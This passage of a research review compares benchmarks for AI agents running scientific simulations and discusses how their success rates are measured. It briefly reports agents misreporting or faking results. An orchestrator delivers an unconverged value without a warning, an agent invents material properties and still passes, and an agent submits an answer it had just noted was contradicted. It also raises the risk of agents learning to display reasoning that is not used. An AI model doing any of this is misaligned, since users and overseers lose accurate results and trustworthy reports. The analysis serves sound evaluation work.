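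The gates can be too strict and too lenient. They test whether the agent follows one procedure exactly, so a starting volume that is off by 0.1% fails, although the error would hardly change the result. They also prevent the agent from going back to repair an earlier stage. But because every stage starts from correct data, the gates can't test how an agent copes with an unusually noisy simulation.

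### What raised the pass rate

Park and colleagues added three components one after another, then gave the models more room to reason.

| Setup | Runs that passed all five gates (%) | Average pass rate per stage (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, low reasoning effort | 29.7 | 78 |
| With file contract and critic | About 68 | 93 |
| With file contract, critic and memory | 74.7 | 94 |
| The same, medium reasoning effort | 90.0 | 98 |

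The last column is the fifth root of the one before it. The stages improved unevenly, as the effect of each component shows.

The file contract requires every executor to save its tables in one standard format (HDF5) with a description. In the baseline, the agent that analysed the output guessed the layout of the LAMMPS log file. It was sometimes wrong and then picked the wrong frame without any error message. The contract eliminated these handoff errors and raised the conditional pass rate of the production stage by 29.9 points.

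The critic consists of two GPT-5 calls that review the full record of a subtask and can send the subtask back with comments. Adding the critic raised the conditional pass rate of the diffusivity stage by 14.8 percentage points. Among runs that reached this stage, the share reporting a coefficient that was wrong but within a factor of two of the correct value fell from 17.8% to 7.5%.

Memory gives the agents the record of an earlier successful run. It helped a little at every stage and added 6.4 points overall. The test was favourable because the records came from the same workflow with a different solvent, which gave the agents a nearly complete solution.

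Raising effort to medium added another 15 points, but Park and colleagues ran that setting 100 times on one solvent, compared with 300 runs for each low-effort setup. They found no notable difference between solvents at low effort.

They also argue that better models won't make such components redundant, because the pass rate falls steadily from stage to stage. This is weak evidence, because a run that fails one stage of a gated test doesn't go on to the next, so the pass rate can't rise along the chain whatever the model. A better argument is that failures compound. If the 90% setup kept its average pass rate per stage, a workflow four times as long would succeed 66% of the time.

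### How bad the errors are

A pass rate doesn't distinguish trivial deviations from errors that ruin the result, so Park and colleagues had experts grade errors by severity. A benign error leaves the result valid. A loud error crashes the simulation or gives an obviously impossible result, even if the run finishes normally. A silent error makes the result invalid without either of these signs. The same setting can cause all three kinds of error. If the instructions call for a timestep of 2 femtoseconds, using 1 would be benign, 3 silent and 10 loud.

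Tests of the LAMMPS executor alone show how concentrated silent errors can be. In one task, the executor, based on GPT-5-mini, passed once in 100 attempts at writing a script to record the mean squared displacement of lithium ions. Every failed script used the `com` option, which subtracts the drift of the lithium ions, when it should have subtracted the drift of the whole system.

If the N ions moved independently, that option would lower the coefficient by a fraction 1/N. A box of about 1,000 atoms at a typical concentration holds around seven lithium ions, so the result would be roughly 14% too low, an error too small to notice by looking at the result. Repeating the run wouldn't expose it either, because nearly every run has the same error. When a second model (GPT-5) marked the relevant passages of the LAMMPS manual, the pass rate rose to 66%.

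For a harder task, depositing copper on a surface, five scripts written with the stronger GPT-5.4 contained two loud errors and no silent ones. A loud error crashes the script, so the agent can see it and try again.

### Thirty complete runs

Park and colleagues then had Paimon carry out the electrolyte workflow 30 times with real simulations, at medium effort, with the file contract and the critic but without memory. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors, four had silent errors and none had loud errors. The silent error rate was 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 30%.

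The gates would have caught four of the eight faulty runs. In the other four, the orchestrator broke a rule about noisy data. The procedure calls for another nanosecond of simulation if a straight line fits the mean squared displacement too poorly (an R² below 0.97). The fit fell slightly short in these runs, but the orchestrator reported the coefficient anyway. In three of them it warned the user and recommended a longer run, and the experts graded the errors as benign. In the fourth it gave no warning, and the experts graded the error as silent. In three of the error-free runs, the orchestrator extended the simulation as instructed.

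The user's request may have contributed, since it asked for a "quick" simulation and the orchestrator cited this. The severity grade depends on the report as well as the physics, because the same unconverged number can be graded benign or silent depending on one sentence in the report.

These counts imply that the gates would have caught three of the four silent errors and one of the four benign ones. The gates would therefore pass 26 of the 30 runs. Judged by severity, 26 runs also give the user a usable result, but that group includes the run with the benign error the gates would catch and excludes the run with the silent error they would miss.

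For comparison, a single GPT-5 agent with the same procedure and tools also did the workflow 30 times. Seventeen runs had no errors, 12 had silent errors and one had a loud error. The agent used 55% as many output tokens, but in four runs it skipped the tritium step, which doubled the computing time for pre-equilibration. The gap in silent errors is probably real, but it may come more from the critic than from the division of labour, since Park and colleagues don't list a critic among the single agent's components. They note that a better single agent may be possible.

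### SciAgentGym: chains of small tools

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested many models on many short workflows. Its environment, released in February 2026, has 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, life sciences and materials science. Most wrap a function from an established package, such as pymatgen. Each tool has declared input and output types, such as a number, a matrix or a molecule written as text.

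These types define a dependency graph, with an arrow from tool A to tool B if some output of A has a type that B accepts as an input. To build a chain, a program starts from a final tool and works backwards. For each input, it either fills in a constant or picks a tool that could supply the value, preferring the usual order of database query, computation, analysis and plotting. It then runs the chain to get real outputs, and a language model writes a question that the chain answers. Matching types doesn't ensure that a chain makes sense, since a number from one tool can fill any numeric input, even if it is the wrong quantity.

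Shen and colleagues used the graph to make training data. The test, SciAgentBench, has 259 tasks from existing question sets, each with a sequence of steps that an expert verified. The researchers started with about 5,000 candidates and dropped those that four leading models answered correctly more than half the time on average.

A task has several sub-questions and counts as solved only if all the answers are right. A second score also rewards short solutions:

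SPL = average of S × L / max(P, L)

where S is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, L is the number of steps in the expert's solution and P the number the agent took. An agent that solves a four-step task in eight steps gets 0.5. It gets no bonus for using fewer than four.

The table gives success rates in percent by the length of the expert's solution. The last column gives the highest success rate that would be possible on the long tasks if errors were independent. It assumes that all the short tasks had three steps and all the long ones eight, which is the most generous case.

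| Model | Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | 8 or more steps | 8 or more, upper limit if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 58.8 | 38.4 | 34.6 | 24 |
| Grok 4.1 | 50.0 | 43.9 | 28.6 | 16 |
| o3 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 23.1 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.4 | 36.5 | 20.3 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2 | 33.6 | 17.3 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 17.4 | 9.2 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4 | 25.2 | 7.0 | 11 |
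| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57.1 | 22.6 | 4.6 | 22 |

Every model did worse on longer tasks, but the formula predicts the size of the drop poorly. The scores of GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and o3 fell less than they would have if errors were independent, and Qwen3-VL-235B's fell far more. There are only 79 long tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

How the test was built probably explains some of the better-than-predicted results. Dropping the easy questions leaves short tasks that are hard for their length, which makes each step look less reliable than it is. The strongest models also didn't follow the expert's steps one by one. GPT-5 made 3.4 tool calls per task on average, although most tasks have at least four steps, and it solved 32.3% of the tasks without tools and 41.3% with them.

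The weaker models often got stuck. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 calls per task. On one problem about a twisted rod, a version of this model repeated the same two stress calculations from the seventh round until it reached the limit of 50. The tool returned valid numbers every time, so no error message interrupted it.

Shen and colleagues also examined 6,617 failed tool calls. For the median model, the next action differed from the failed one only 32.9% of the time. Retrying the same tool with new inputs worked in 6.6% of cases, and switching to another tool or approach worked in 15.3%. The models could not have fixed some of these failures, because a toolkit needed to pass only 75% of its automated tests. In one published run, a tool that calculates reflections from a thin film crashed because of a fault in its own output, and Claude Sonnet 4 then got the right answer from a different tool.

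Training on the generated chains, which included failed calls followed by corrections, helped most on long tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 7.0% to 20.3% on tasks of eight or more steps and by one point on the shortest tasks. The training used the same toolkit as the test, so the gain may be smaller with unfamiliar tools.

### Why some agents lose so little

In CompMat-Bench, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 92% of the fully guided workflow runs, slightly higher than its pass rate on single tasks. The product formula can be tested with the failure counts from Zhang and colleagues. Seven of the eight workflows have three stages, so cubing the single-task pass rate gives a rough prediction of the workflow pass rate. The table compares this prediction with one that counts only scientific errors.

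| Model | Predicted from all errors (%) | Predicted from scientific errors only (%) | Workflow runs passed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74 | 88 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71 | 88 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29 | 64 | 42 |

Multiplying the overall pass rates underestimates workflow success for all three models. Operational errors caused about half of the single-task failures. In the workflows, they caused no failures for these models except in runs that hit the time limit, because an agent that runs the programs itself can fix a rejected input.

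Counting only scientific errors brings the prediction close to the actual result for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the prediction is no better, at nine points too high instead of eight too low. For DeepSeek it is 22 points too high. The six runs that hit the time limit account for that gap, since 16 of DeepSeek's 24 runs (67%) had no scientific error. Across all three models, the formula predicts between 14 and 15 workflow runs with a scientific error, and there were 15. This close match is partly luck, because each model had only 24 runs and the count of stages is crude.

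The results of the three studies are therefore compatible. Errors that the agent can see and repair don't accumulate, as the gains from extra program calls on FoamBench also suggest, but errors that it can't see compound from stage to stage. Paimon's tools test the syntax of every LAMMPS script before submission, so its gates mostly measure the errors left after this kind of repair. Many of the models in SciAgentBench received error messages and repeated the failed call, which has the same effect as not seeing the error. They were also about a year older than those in CompMat-Bench.

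The effect of reduced guidance fits this explanation. Most of the extra workflow failures were wrong implementations, which seldom produce an error message.

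## Judging how an agent reasoned: Corral

Most benchmarks grade an agent's result against something the builders already know, such as a reference value or a stress limit. A right answer is only weak evidence that the agent reasoned soundly, but a researcher who gives an agent an open question has no known answer to check against and must judge the result partly by how the agent reached it.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, gave agents artificial networks of 20 genes, each with one hidden fault. The agents experimented by raising, lowering or blocking genes, then named the fault and proposed a change to restore the healthy state. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty, but Opus named the right fault in only 11 and Sonnet in 7. An agent can restore a network without identifying the fault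 because changing a gene downstream can compensate for it.

A right answer with a wrong explanation may not carry over to new cases. In the position paper *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a coding agent had to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model, and 4 of 8 runs with two other models, the agent reached a result that looked right through reasoning that failed once conditions changed.

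### Eight environments

LamaLab's *Corral*, released in April 2026, scores an agent's reasoning as well as its answer. Kevin Jablonka's group in Jena and N. M. Anoop Krishnan's in Delhi ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in total. These models are now well behind the best ones. The groups used two simple harnesses. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning before each action, while tool calling only requires it to make the calls.

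Each of the eight environments has its own tools, tasks and scoring function. The table gives the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ReAct, in percent.

| Environment | The agent's job | Easiest level | Hardest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalyst surfaces | Place a molecule on a crystal surface | 100 | One level only |
| Machine learning | Train a model to predict formation energies | 73 | One level only |
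| Molecular dynamics | Compute material properties with LAMMPS | 53 | 70 |
| Atomic force microscopy | Scan a surface with a real microscope and analyse the data | 100 | 0 |
| Retrosynthesis | Plan a way to make a molecule within a budget | 85 | 38 |
| Circuits | Work out a hidden resistor network from measurements | 73 | One level only |
| Wet chemistry | Identify unknown ions with simulated reagents | 60 | 28 |
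| Spectroscopy | Identify a molecule from its spectra | 42 | 39 |

The levels differ in complexity, guidance or both. For the microscope, the easiest level specifies every scan setting and the hardest gives only the objective. Many tasks have subtasks, which experts sorted into retrieval, execution, reasoning and validation. Most combinations of model and harness scored lower on reasoning and validation than on retrieval and execution.

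### A molecular dynamics task

The agent in the molecular dynamics environment has eight tools, which it can use to fetch a crystal structure from the Materials Project, convert it to LAMMPS format, look up force fields, run simulations and analyse the logs. The easier level prescribes the simulation protocol, while at the harder level the agent chooses the parameters, the heating or cooling schedule and the method of analysis. The scoring function compares the result with a target. For example, the agent's value for the self-diffusivity of molten silica must be within 20% of the target.

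The harder level did not clearly lower the scores. The published rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ReAct correspond to 8 successes in 15 runs at the easier level and 7 in 10 at the harder one. With tool calling, they correspond to 12 in 15 and 6 in 10. With so few runs, we can't conclude much about the effect of guidance from this environment.

Each of the three models answered 19 of 20 reasoning questions about molecular dynamics correctly. One question is about a mean squared displacement that levels off because the trajectory has wrapped coordinates, the same problem as in the molten-salt example. Yet GPT-4o solved at most 20% of the runs at either level.

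While simulating silicon in one Corral run, GPT-4o mistook a folder called "SW" for the force-field file and wrote its path into the script. Three errors and rewrites later, LAMMPS reported that all eight atoms were lost, and the agent blamed the heating rate. Corral's analysis of the run lists six hypotheses and no revisions to any of them.

### Turning a run into a graph

The Corral team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate about 620 runs. They used only ReAct runs, because these contain written reasoning. The model labels the messages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, and supports each label with a quotation. It then draws arrows between the labeled messages. An arrow can mean that a test addresses a hypothesis, that evidence informs a judgment or contradicts a hypothesis, or that a new hypothesis replaces an old one. A program then searches the resulting graph for fixed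 patterns. The table gives the percentage of runs that contain each pattern at least once.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored evidence: no later step uses a tool's output | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Untested claim: no test addresses a hypothesis | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Revision: contrary evidence leads to a new hypothesis | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Unresolved contradiction: the hypothesis stays despite contrary evidence | 23 | 24 | 8 |
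| Converging tests: several independent tests address one hypothesis | 13 | 2 | 6 |

Across all the annotated runs, 68% had ignored evidence, 53% had an untested claim and 26% had a revision.

Some of these cases are plainly bad science. In a spectroscopy run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to the simulation and submitted the same ester.

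The overall percentages are harder to interpret. The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent, but Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* presents it as how often agents changed course when evidence contradicted them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed course in 41% of its runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, so it may have revised more often than not when it met contrary evidence, though some runs could contain both patterns.

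The 68% also sounds worse than it may be, because one unused output is enough. Suppose a run has 20 tool outputs and the agent uses each of them with a probability of 94.5%. It would then ignore at least one in

1 − 0.945<sup>20</sup> ≈ 68%

of its runs.

### How reliable the coding is

Three experts reviewed the annotations of 25 runs. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of the items and with the annotating model on 95.7%. The usual correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, is

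κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. Among the experts it was only 0.07. The Corral team prefers an adjusted kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, which makes it 2p<sub>o</sub> − 1, or 0.85.

Kappa is low because the experts judged nearly every label correct. Two experts who each approved a random 96% of the labels would also agree about 92% of the time. The review therefore supports the labels as a whole, but it doesn't show that the experts objected to the same labels. For *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), two researchers independently coded 11 trajectories with a different rubric and reached a kappa of 0.94.

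Missing arrows are a bigger concern, because evidence counts as ignored when its arrow is missing. The experts seem to have judged labels that the annotating model had already made, which would not reveal many omissions. The model was told to omit an arrow when uncertain. It also read 20 messages at a time, so it could easily miss a judgment that used evidence from 30 messages earlier. Because it had to label every tool output as evidence, a message confirming that a file was saved may count as ignored evidence.

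The published revision rates also conflict. The rates of 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for GPT-4o come from an appendix table, but the appendix text gives 4% and 1%. The text may describe the first round of annotation, before the team rewrote its prompts. If so, the new prompts raised the rate about tenfold for Claude and twentyfold for GPT-4o.

### How much the model explains

The Corral team fitted a statistical model to the success rates. They attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model and 1.5% to the harness, but their appendix instead gives 45.2% for the base model, with 41.4% as the lower end of the interval. Most of the rest comes from the environment and its level (32.5%) and from the individual task (20.7%). Kumar and colleagues also found in MDGYM that the language model matters far more than the harness.

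But the statistical model has no term for how well a harness suits a particular model, and this mattered a lot for GPT-OSS-120B. It solved none of the catalyst runs with ReAct and all of them with tool calling. On the easier molecular dynamics tasks, its success rate rose from 7% to 60%. Malformed responses, such as invalid tool arguments or missing tags, affected 41% of its runs. The two harnesses are also very similar. LamaLab offers others that add planning or reflection steps, but the experiments didn't include them.

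Research on coding agents is mixed on whether the model or the harness matters more. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), two agents with the same model agree on 85 to 93% of tasks whatever their harness, while agents with the same harness and different models agree on 47 to 88%. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) examined behaviour instead of success and found that the harness explained more of the variance than the model in 44 of 63 comparisons. But in long exploratory runs, which are probably the closest to research, the model explained more in 12 of 18 comparisons.

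### The 2025 version

An earlier version of the project, *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents*, appeared as a workshop paper in 2025. It covered four environments: molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. The harness made little difference there either. The researchers attributed success mainly to how well the tools fit the task, which they measured by embedding similarity, a comparison of texts converted to vectors. A better harness could not make up for a poor fit. They concluded that scientific agents may need as much expert work on their tools as the agents were supposed to save.

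The 2025 result favours building better tools, while the 2026 result favours training better models. The newer experiments don't refute the older explanation, because every model had the same tools within an environment. Any effect of tool fit would therefore be part of the 32.5% that the statistical model assigns to the environment and its level. The 2026 experiments varied how fully the tools were documented, which had almost no effect, but a longer description doesn't help an agent that lacks the right tool.

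### Training or a better harness

To see whether context could improve the reasoning, the Corral team replayed the opening steps of an earlier successful run and let the agent continue. In the environments where the agent builds a workflow, replaying just one or two steps raised the success rate. In spectroscopy, wet chemistry and retrosynthesis, the rate rose only when the replay stopped one or two steps before the end, by which point the earlier agent had done most of the work. The team concludes that better harnesses alone can't fix the reasoning and that developers must train models on it directly, and suggests using Corral's environments to do so.

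The replay experiment doesn't test a harness that makes the agent check its hypotheses. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) describe one for materials research in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. The agent must register each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. In an ordinary planning harness, GPT-5.5 spent 83% of its coded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the new harness, it went through the whole cycle of testing and revision, but this is weak evidence of better science because the harness requires those steps. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these severely enough.

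*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for harnesses. Its agent keeps a set of competing causal models and revises them after each experiment. The agent gave more accurate explanations and predictions than the baseline agents in physics, chemistry and materials, and biology.

Gogleva and colleagues narrowed down where the reasoning fails. In 91% of the relevant sessions, the agent had run an experiment that could distinguish the true fault from a rival, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. They then gave models a full experimental record with two candidate faults. When the record included the result each fault would produce, the models picked the right one 88 to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out those results themselves, they did so only 51 to 74% of the time. A harness that simulates each hypothesis might therefore help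 a lot, although the predictions here came from the true network, which a working scientist doesn't have.

Training has a similar limit. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), the environment computes a reward for each step from the exact probability of every possible answer. This needs no LLM judge, but it works only in artificial problems where those probabilities are known.

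### Shortcuts and the appearance of method

The strongest argument against process scores is that they measure what an agent writes down. In GPT-4o's silicon run, the script that lost the atoms pointed to a file inside the SW folder, so the agent had corrected its mistake about the path without stating a new hypothesis. The Corral paper nevertheless presents the run as an example of a belief that was never revised.

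Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, measured this problem with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong numbers. In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 without comment. The answer was right, but the automatic detector recorded no verification. Such silent replacements made up 10 to 85% of the faults whose effect could be traced, depending on the model. When people reviewed the labels, the verification labels were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29.

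A valid route may also need no hypothesis. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) warns against grading agents by a single reference trajectory, because many requests have several valid solutions. Corral has no reference trajectory, but its patterns favour forming and revising hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every catalyst run, and an agent that follows a standard procedure correctly has little to revise.

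The opposite risk is that an agent writes convincing reasoning that has no influence on its answer. For this reason, *GroundEval* (2026) grades only the agent's observable actions, not its written reasoning. An agent trained on Corral's patterns could learn to state hypotheses and revisions without using them to reach its answer.

Corral's own results partly support the objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful of the three models but ignored evidence in the most runs, while GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest in ReAct, did so in the fewest. Claude also made more tool calls, so it had more outputs to ignore. The revision rate is a better guide, since it ranks the models in the same order as their success.

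Corral argues that if an agent ignores contrary evidence and still gets the right answer, nobody knows how reliable it will be on the next problem. The argument is a good one for the ester, where the agent overrode a contradiction it had noticed, but it doesn't cover an agent that corrects an error silently.

Changing the problem can test an agent's reasoning without labeling its written reasoning steps. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* proposes giving the agent a simulation in which the standard method is known to fail and scoring whether it notices. An agent with a valid shortcut could still pass, but fluent reasoning alone would earn no credit.

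## What the success figures measure and how far they can be compared

Success rates for these agents are all percentages, but what counts as a task differs between benchmarks. It may be one job in a desktop program, one step of a published study or the design of a whole device.

| Benchmark | Task unit | What counts as success | Grader | Tolerance | Limit on a run | Strongest models tested, date |
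| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MatToolBench | Desktop or database job | Every check passed | Program | 0.1% on some database values | 50 steps | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6; September 2026 |
| MDGYM | Simulation problem | Every quantity right | Program | 5%, or 2.77σ if larger | 300 seconds plus three times the reference runtime | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5; 2026 |
| CompMat-Bench | Research step, or a workflow of three or four | Every check passed | Program | 10% by default | 1 hour, or 5 for a workflow | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol; late 2026 |
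| AutoMat | Claim from a paper | Score of 4 or 5 out of 5 | LLM judge | About twice the reported tolerance | 72 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4; May 2026 |
| FoamBench | OpenFOAM case | Finished run with the right flow | Program | 10% squared error | 10 program calls | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5; September 2026 |
| FEABench | One number from a COMSOL model | Right kind of quantity and right value | LLM judge and a numerical check | 10% | 20 first attempts, then 20 rounds | Gemini 1.5 Pro; 2025 |
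| Hephaestus-CCX | Part or assembly | Every requirement met | Finite element program | Varies by task | One repair round | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7; May 2026 |
| HALO | Optical device | Design target met | Script by the designing model | Varies by task | Five rounds in one hour | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro; August 2026 |

Three other tests don't fit in the table. Corral has a different scoring rule for each of its eight environments, Paimon's builders repeated a single workflow, and SciAgentBench consists of questions that an agent answers by chaining small tools.

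Scores with the same label can be calculated differently. For partial credit on MatToolBench, Wu and colleagues pool the points from all the tasks for a program, so a seven-point task counts seven times as much as a one-point task. On MDGYM, Kumar and colleagues give each problem one score and average the scores. An agent that passes all seven checks of one task and fails the only check of another would get 88% by the first method and 50% by the second.

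### One run under different rules

Suppose an agent simulates molten salt and must report its density, viscosity and diffusion coefficient. The run finishes normally. The density differs from its reference value by 1%, the viscosity by 8% and the diffusion coefficient by 18%.

| Scoring rule | Result | Published rate if every run were like this one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It runs | Pass | 100% |
| Partial credit, 10% tolerance | 2 of 3 | 67% |
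| Partial credit, 5% tolerance | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Full success, 10% tolerance | Fail | 0% |
| LLM judge with AutoMat's scale | 3 or 4 out of 5 | 0% or 100% |

The judge's verdict depends on how it rates the method. On AutoMat's scale, a score of 4 allows a result within about twice the tolerance, so an 18% error can still count as a success. But if the judge decides the agent fitted the wrong part of the curve, it may give a 3, and the run fails.

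This run could count as a full success under MDGYM's rule, because the rule's tolerance widens for noisy quantities. The viscosity would pass if its reference value had a standard error of 2.9%, and the diffusion coefficient would pass if its reference value had a standard error of 6.5%.

### From 30% to 97.9%

The best agent solved 30% of MDGYM's hard problems, while the best agent on CompMat-Bench passed 97.9% of the single tasks. The 95% confidence intervals, about 21–42% and 93–99%, are too far apart for chance to explain the gap. The number of checks doesn't explain it either, since an MDGYM problem asks for 1.8 quantities on average, while the median CompMat-Bench task has 12 checks and the agent must pass all of them.

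Newer models probably account for much of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than Claude Opus 4.8, and pass rates on the same 94 CompMat-Bench tasks vary by more than 30 points depending on the model. But no model was run on both benchmarks, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models. Running one model on both would settle this fairly cheaply, since Kumar and colleagues spent about $4,000 on their entire project, which included twelve full runs of MDGYM.

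Success rates also depend heavily on which problems are chosen. In MDGYM, differences between problems explain 31.1% of the variance in scores, nearly twice the share explained by differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 22 of the 50 problems in one set, but in three attempts at a different set of 50 it solved 2, 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of guidance in CompMat-Bench by varying it on the same tasks. Guidance made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate on single tasks. It is in any case unlikely to be the main difference between CompMat-Bench and MDGYM, since MDGYM's descriptions usually state the method too.

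Splitting a job into steps helped the weaker models a lot. On MDGYM, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did far better when they only had to analyse correct simulation output. The strongest agents on CompMat-Bench did not need this help, since they passed nearly all of their fully guided workflow runs. Those workflows are the closest match to MDGYM's hard problems because the agent runs the whole calculation from a description of the method. So for the strongest agents, neither guidance nor task length explains most of the gap between the two benchmarks. However, a CompMat-Bench workflow also comes with five hours and 128 processor cores, so the comparison is imperfect.

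The effect of time limits depends on how fast the model is, because both benchmarks use wall-clock time, which includes the model's thinking. On CompMat-Bench's single tasks, the median passing run took 1.5 minutes for GPT-6.1 Sol and 18 minutes for Gemini 4 Argon. A model as slow as Argon could run out of time on an MDGYM problem with a short reference simulation, even with a sound plan. Extra time barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MDGYM, but Kumar and colleagues didn't repeat that test with the other models.

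Time limits lowered the score of Qwen3.8-Max, which passed 8 of 24 workflow runs with reduced guidance. Fourteen of its 16 failed runs reached the five-hour limit, so it passed 8 of the 10 runs that finished in time. The unfinished runs may have been harder, but the published 33% largely measures speed.

The effect of the tolerance is still unknown. Kumar and colleagues release the trajectories, so anyone could regrade the MDGYM answers with a 10% tolerance without running a new simulation.

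### How certain a rate is

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 18 of 24 workflow runs with reduced guidance, or 75%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how far such a rate may be from the true one:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.75 and n = 24, the Wilson interval runs from about 55 to 88%. The simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol passed all 24 of its fully guided workflow runs, so the simpler formula would give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 86 to 100%.

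Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, but these 24 runs are three attempts at each of eight workflows. An agent that misunderstands a workflow will probably fail it three times. If the results of attempts at the same workflow have a correlation of ρ, the runs carry about as much information as

24 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs on single tasks suggest that ρ is high. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 17 of 20 tasks five times out of five, two tasks four times and one task never, which works out to a correlation of about 0.7. With that value, the 24 runs are worth about 10, and the interval widens to about 44 to 92%. If every workflow gave the same result three times, only eight independent results would remain, and the interval would run from 41 to 93%. Workflow results may vary more than single-task results, so 0.7 is only a rough guide.

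Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare models. They draw 200 problems at random from their list, with repeats allowed, and keep all the runs on each problem together. They then recompute the difference between two models, and repeat this 10,000 times. Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT 5.5 by 4.8 points averaged over the three harnesses, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.8. But the lead comes entirely from one harness, OpenHands, so they don't claim that Opus is better in general.

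### Figures from a system's own builders

Developers usually test a new system on tasks they wrote themselves. According to Kumar and colleagues, the test sets for molecular dynamics agents have ranged from 4 to 40 problems. A perfect score on a small set is weak evidence, since eight passes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate of 68%.

*PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes a system for heat-flow simulations in which agents fill in the settings of a finite element solver that the team had already checked. The headline success rate is 97.8%. On the first try, 85.4% of tasks succeeded. Another 10.3% succeeded after a further solver call or a debugging step, and the remaining 4.3% failed once without a retry.

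Adhikari and colleagues write that retries raise the system's success rate from 85.4% to 97.8%, but the first figure is a share of tasks and the second is a share of simulation runs. The system completed 85.4% of tasks on the first attempt. Adding the tasks that succeeded later gives 95.7%, the most that retries can account for. The 97.8% covers 1,369 runs, 805 of which came from an automated sweep through parameter values. Retries tend to lower the success rate per run, because a task that fails once and then succeeds adds a failure to the count. If the tasks that succeeded later took two runs each and all others took one, 100 tasks would produce about 110 runs, of which about 87% would succeed.

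Attempts were also hard to count because the system's logger copied the latest run identifier into every step of a task, which made several attempts look like one. Adhikari and colleagues therefore counted calls to the solver tool. Retries can also happen inside the agent. In one setup, the agent failed 12 of 50 test tasks, but only three after the team added a rule that restarts an attempt that ends early without a simulation. The 94% success rate for that setup therefore includes some second attempts.

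A run can also count as a success in these figures when its physics is wrong. To show this, Adhikari and colleagues invented three materials and put their properties in a database. An agent without access to the database completed all ten tasks involving these materials by making up the properties. One material had a thermal conductivity of 312 watts per metre-kelvin, but the agent used values between 0.15 and 0.35. In one problem, the made-up values made the calculated maximum temperature 949 K too high.

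Checking only the temperature can miss wrong material properties. In three of the seven problems that Adhikari and colleagues recomputed, the wrong properties left the temperatures unchanged. The steady temperature between edges held at fixed temperatures doesn't depend on the conductivity of a uniform material. Adhikari and colleagues therefore also score how close the agent's material properties are to the true ones. The agent without the database scored 0.34 out of 1 on the ten tasks.

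Tests by outsiders remove some of these problems. Kumar and colleagues, for example, tested other people's harnesses on tasks that the harness developers had not chosen. But outsiders can also favour one side. Shi and Zhang wrote pages of OpenFOAM advice for the general harnesses and compared the results with published scores for the specialised systems. Developers may also use only part of a public benchmark. *MatOS* (2026), which describes a software system for materials research agents, includes a test on 42 chemistry and materials cases from SciAgentGym. The result can't be compared with the published rates for all 259 tasks in SciAgentBench.

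### Cost as a measure

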